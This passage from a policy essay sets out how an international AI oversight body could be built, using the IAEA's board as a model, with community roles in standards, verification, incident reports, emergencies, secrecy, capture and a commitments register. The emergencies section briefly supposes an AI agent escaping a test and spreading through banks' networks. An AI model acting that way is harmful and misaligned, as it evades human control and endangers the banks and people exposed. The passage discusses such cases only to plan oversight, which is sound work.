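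Støre compared his proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its Board of Governors has 35 members and fills its seats in two ways under Article VI of the agency's statute:

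- **Designated seats.** Each year the outgoing board names the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology. It adds the most advanced state from any of eight world regions that the ten don't cover. In practice this has filled 13 seats.
- **Elected seats.** All the member states together elect the other 22, for two-year terms. Latin America gets five of these, Africa gets four, other regions have their own shares, and two seats rotate between regions.

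Each governor has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority.

If an AI body copied this rule, the United States and China would sit on its board for as long as they led the field. Africa and Latin America would each have a permanent place too, even without a frontier developer, because the most advanced country in each region would qualify. Latin America has no members in the Network, so it would immediately be better represented.

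Most countries would get much less. Latin America and the Caribbean have 33 states. If one held a designated seat and the other 32 took turns in the five elected ones, Barbados would serve for two years out of every 13. In Africa, 53 states would share four seats, so each would serve for two years out of every 26 or so, or slightly more often when the region won a rotating seat. Real elections don't follow strict turns, and large countries usually win seats more often. A government that has to wait a decade for a seat needs a way to raise problems in the meantime, such as a right to put items on the board's agenda.

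How the body defines "advanced" also matters a lot. The IAEA's statute counts producing source materials, such as uranium, as part of being advanced in nuclear technology. An AI body could similarly count data work, minerals or language data, which would improve Kenya's chances.

But the board itself would apply the definition, and politics can affect its choice. In 1977 the IAEA's board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, in protest at apartheid. Few people would now defend South Africa's claim to the seat, even though its nuclear industry was considered more advanced than Egypt's.

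Countries without frontier developers could easily hold 18 of the 35 seats, a majority. That would appeal to them, but it gives the United States and China a reason to stay out or withhold models. The IAEA partly avoided this problem because most of its inspections take place in states without nuclear weapons, which accepted them by treaty. An AI body would mainly need to inspect companies in a few powerful states that have not accepted similar inspections.

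All 35 governors represent governments, so an exact copy would do nothing directly for the bank's customer.

### What people could do in each task

The Call suggests four tasks for a new institution: setting standards, verifying compliance, sharing incident reports and convening states when a threshold is reached. Its second demand assigns incident reports to governments and regional organisations, but a new body would be an obvious place to collect them. Communities can't usefully take part in all four tasks in the same way.

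| Task | Feasible level of participation | By whom | At what stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Setting the agenda, and voting on which harms to cover | Delegates whom unions, patients' groups, Indigenous peoples and others choose for themselves | From the first draft |
| Verifying compliance | Attending, under secrecy rules | Security-cleared experts whom communities nominate | When inspectors plan their checks and review the results |
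| Sharing incident reports | Being able to complain, with a right to an answer | Anyone who suffers or notices harm, such as a bank customer or a nurse | As soon as the harm appears |
| Convening states at a threshold | Voting for states, being consulted for communities | Member states, with advice from hospitals, banks and community delegates | When states agree emergency powers, and again in a review afterwards |

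Setting standards offers affected communities the most room to participate, because the work is slow and little of it is secret. Community delegates could vote on whether developers must test medical translation in every language they advertise, and leave the sample size for those tests to statisticians.

In verification, inspectors check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and fixed the problems it found. Most affected people have no special knowledge of this, but data workers may. For example, if a company claimed that trained staff reviewed every dangerous answer its model gave, the workers who did the reviewing would know whether that was true.

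Incident reporting could involve the most people, possibly too many. Zeng and colleagues cite figures from the OECD's incident monitor that rise from about 400 incidents in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. A small team could read 8,000 reports a year, or 32 every working day, but the body could investigate only a few of them. It should choose those by the severity of the harm, not the number of complaints.

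Communities can do less while the body is convening states than during its other work, because governments may have only days to agree on a response if, for example, a model becomes able to break into most banks.

### Secret information

A verification body would handle trade secrets that developers want to keep from each other and details that could help an attacker, such as an unpatched flaw in banking software. Officials will say that, for that reason, community delegates can't attend its meetings.

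The body could let communities nominate experts, who would then have to pass a security check. For example, an association of bank customers in the Caribbean could propose three software engineers, and the body could clear one of them to read the test results. She could check whether anyone had tested the programs that small banks use, then tell the customers whether the tests had addressed their concern, without describing any flaws.

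In some British national security cases, a lawyer called a special advocate sees secret evidence and argues on behalf of a person who can't see it. After reading the evidence, the advocate usually can't discuss the case with that person. If affected communities nominated an expert with security clearance to represent them, she would face the same problem. The communities couldn't tell whether she had argued well, or at all, so they would have great difficulty holding her to account.

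To reduce this problem, the body could let communities agree on questions before the expert sees anything, and let her publish yes-or-no answers to them. It could also give her the right to record publicly that she disagreed with a decision, even if she couldn't give her reasons.

Whoever runs the security check on community nominees can use it to reject those they find inconvenient. If the developer's home government runs it, that government can veto nominees without saying so. An international vetting panel that must give reasons for its decisions, at least to the nominee, would be safer, but it's unclear whether the United States or China would accept one.

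The case for secrecy is weak for most of the evidence communities care about. For example, knowing that a tool mistranslates "antibiotics" would not help anyone carry out an attack. The repository promised in Paris could include such findings from the start, and officials should have to justify each one they withhold.

### Emergencies

The other common reason for leaving affected communities out is the need to act quickly. For example, a body that has to stop an AI agent from spreading through banks' networks can't wait for a citizens' assembly.

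A new body can settle the difficult questions about its powers before an emergency, when affected communities would have months to comment. Member states could agree on a mandate that says who may act, what triggers the power, which measures are available and when they lapse. For example, if an AI agent escapes a test, a duty committee of five might be able to ask the developer to shut it down and warn every exposed state within 24 hours. Communities commenting on the mandate might ask for warnings in their own languages, or for hospitals to keep access to a model they use for translation while everyone else loses it.

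A review would follow within, say, 90 days. People harmed by the attack or the shutdown could give evidence, and the committee would have to explain its choices publicly. The World Health Organization's temporary recommendations in a health emergency are a partial precedent. They expire after three months unless the WHO extends them, so officials have to reconsider them.

This arrangement works for emergencies that somebody foresaw. In an unforeseen emergency, the committee will stretch its mandate or do nothing, and the review will come too late for some of the people harmed. The arrangement also depends on a power that doesn't yet exist, since the companies that signed the Paris declaration promised only to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their own control.

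### Capture by companies and states

A body that is open to outsiders can still serve the developers it is supposed to oversee. Developers have the best engineers, the models and the money to follow every meeting. Governments may want a domestic AI company to succeed, or may set up a friendly charity and claim that it represents data workers.

A new body could let affected communities choose their own delegates, as the Global Fund does, which would make it harder for governments to fill those seats with friendly charities. Giving the delegations a separate budget matters just as much. Ten delegations, each with two staff at $60,000 a year per person and $20,000 a year for travel and translation, would cost $1.4 million a year. If member states paid this as a fixed part of their dues, a single government couldn't cut off a delegation that annoyed it, though a group of governments could still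 vote to cut all ten.

Delegates should also have to declare their other income and step down after a few years. A delegate from Nairobi who has lived in Geneva for a decade and hopes for a job at OpenAI may no longer represent the people back home.

These rules would make delegates more independent, but they wouldn't give them access to laboratories. In the Paris declaration, developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which makes it easy for them to refuse. Even an honest delegation can approve a dangerous model if it sees only what the developer chooses to show. Protection against capture therefore requires a legal duty to give inspectors access, which only governments can impose on companies.

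### Deadlock

If ten delegations and 35 governments each had a veto, the body would probably decide nothing. In most cases, communities should have a right to be consulted instead, with a fixed time to comment and a written reply before the board votes.

Officials can consult affected communities and then ignore them. Requiring a larger majority when community delegates formally object would give the delegates more influence without letting them block a decision. On a board of 35 with everyone voting, an ordinary decision would need 18 votes, while one the delegates objected to could need two thirds, or 24.

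That rule should apply only when the board wants to loosen a safeguard. If it applied to every decision, an objection would also make it harder to restrict a dangerous model, and a developer could block restrictions by winning over a few delegates.

Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim in some cases. Under some readings of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, they could refuse to let the body record their language for its tests, so consulting them wouldn't be enough. The body could respect a refusal without risking deadlock by leaving the language out.

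### A public register of commitments

Many promises that leaders make about AI safety are not followed up after the meeting. Global Network Initiative reports that participants in its May 2026 workshop on the Swiss summit wanted a public register of such promises, with named owners, timelines, a review halfway between summits and some form of independent monitoring. They discussed several models, including a traffic-light system for tracking recommendations from the UN's human rights reviews. A new body could keep such a register from the start.

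The register might, for example, name one official at each participating safety institute as responsible for the Paris promise to publish evaluation findings, and set a deadline, perhaps 30 June 2027. It would also specify the evidence needed to show the promise had been met, such as a published result for every model the institute had tested by then. An independent reviewer would rate the promise as met, partly met or missed. Anyone could challenge the rating with evidence, and the reviewer would have to reply.

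Participants also discussed the model of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which has a useful method for catching false reports. Oil and mining companies disclose what they paid a government, and the government discloses what it received, so a discrepancy suggests that one of the reports may be wrong. AI developers could similarly disclose which institutes they gave access to and for how long, and the institutes could disclose what access they received.

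The register would work badly with the commitments that governments and companies tend to make. In Paris, the signatories recognised "the value of" better incident reporting and agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. No reviewer could mark either commitment as missed. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions. A register might also make promises vaguer, since governments and companies would want to avoid being marked as missing them. The body could discourage this by accepting only entries with an owner and a deadline, and by publishing a separate list of promises that had neither.

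Missing a deadline must also have consequences. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, does not object to the contents of the Paris declaration, but he told Global News that it will never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

Bad publicity may be enough to influence a company that is trying to win over hospitals or investors, but probably not one that believes it is in a race with China. The extractive industries initiative can suspend a country that falls behind, but an AI developer could ignore suspension from a voluntary register. Without waiting for a treaty, governments that buy AI could penalize developers by refusing contracts to any whose safety commitments were overdue.
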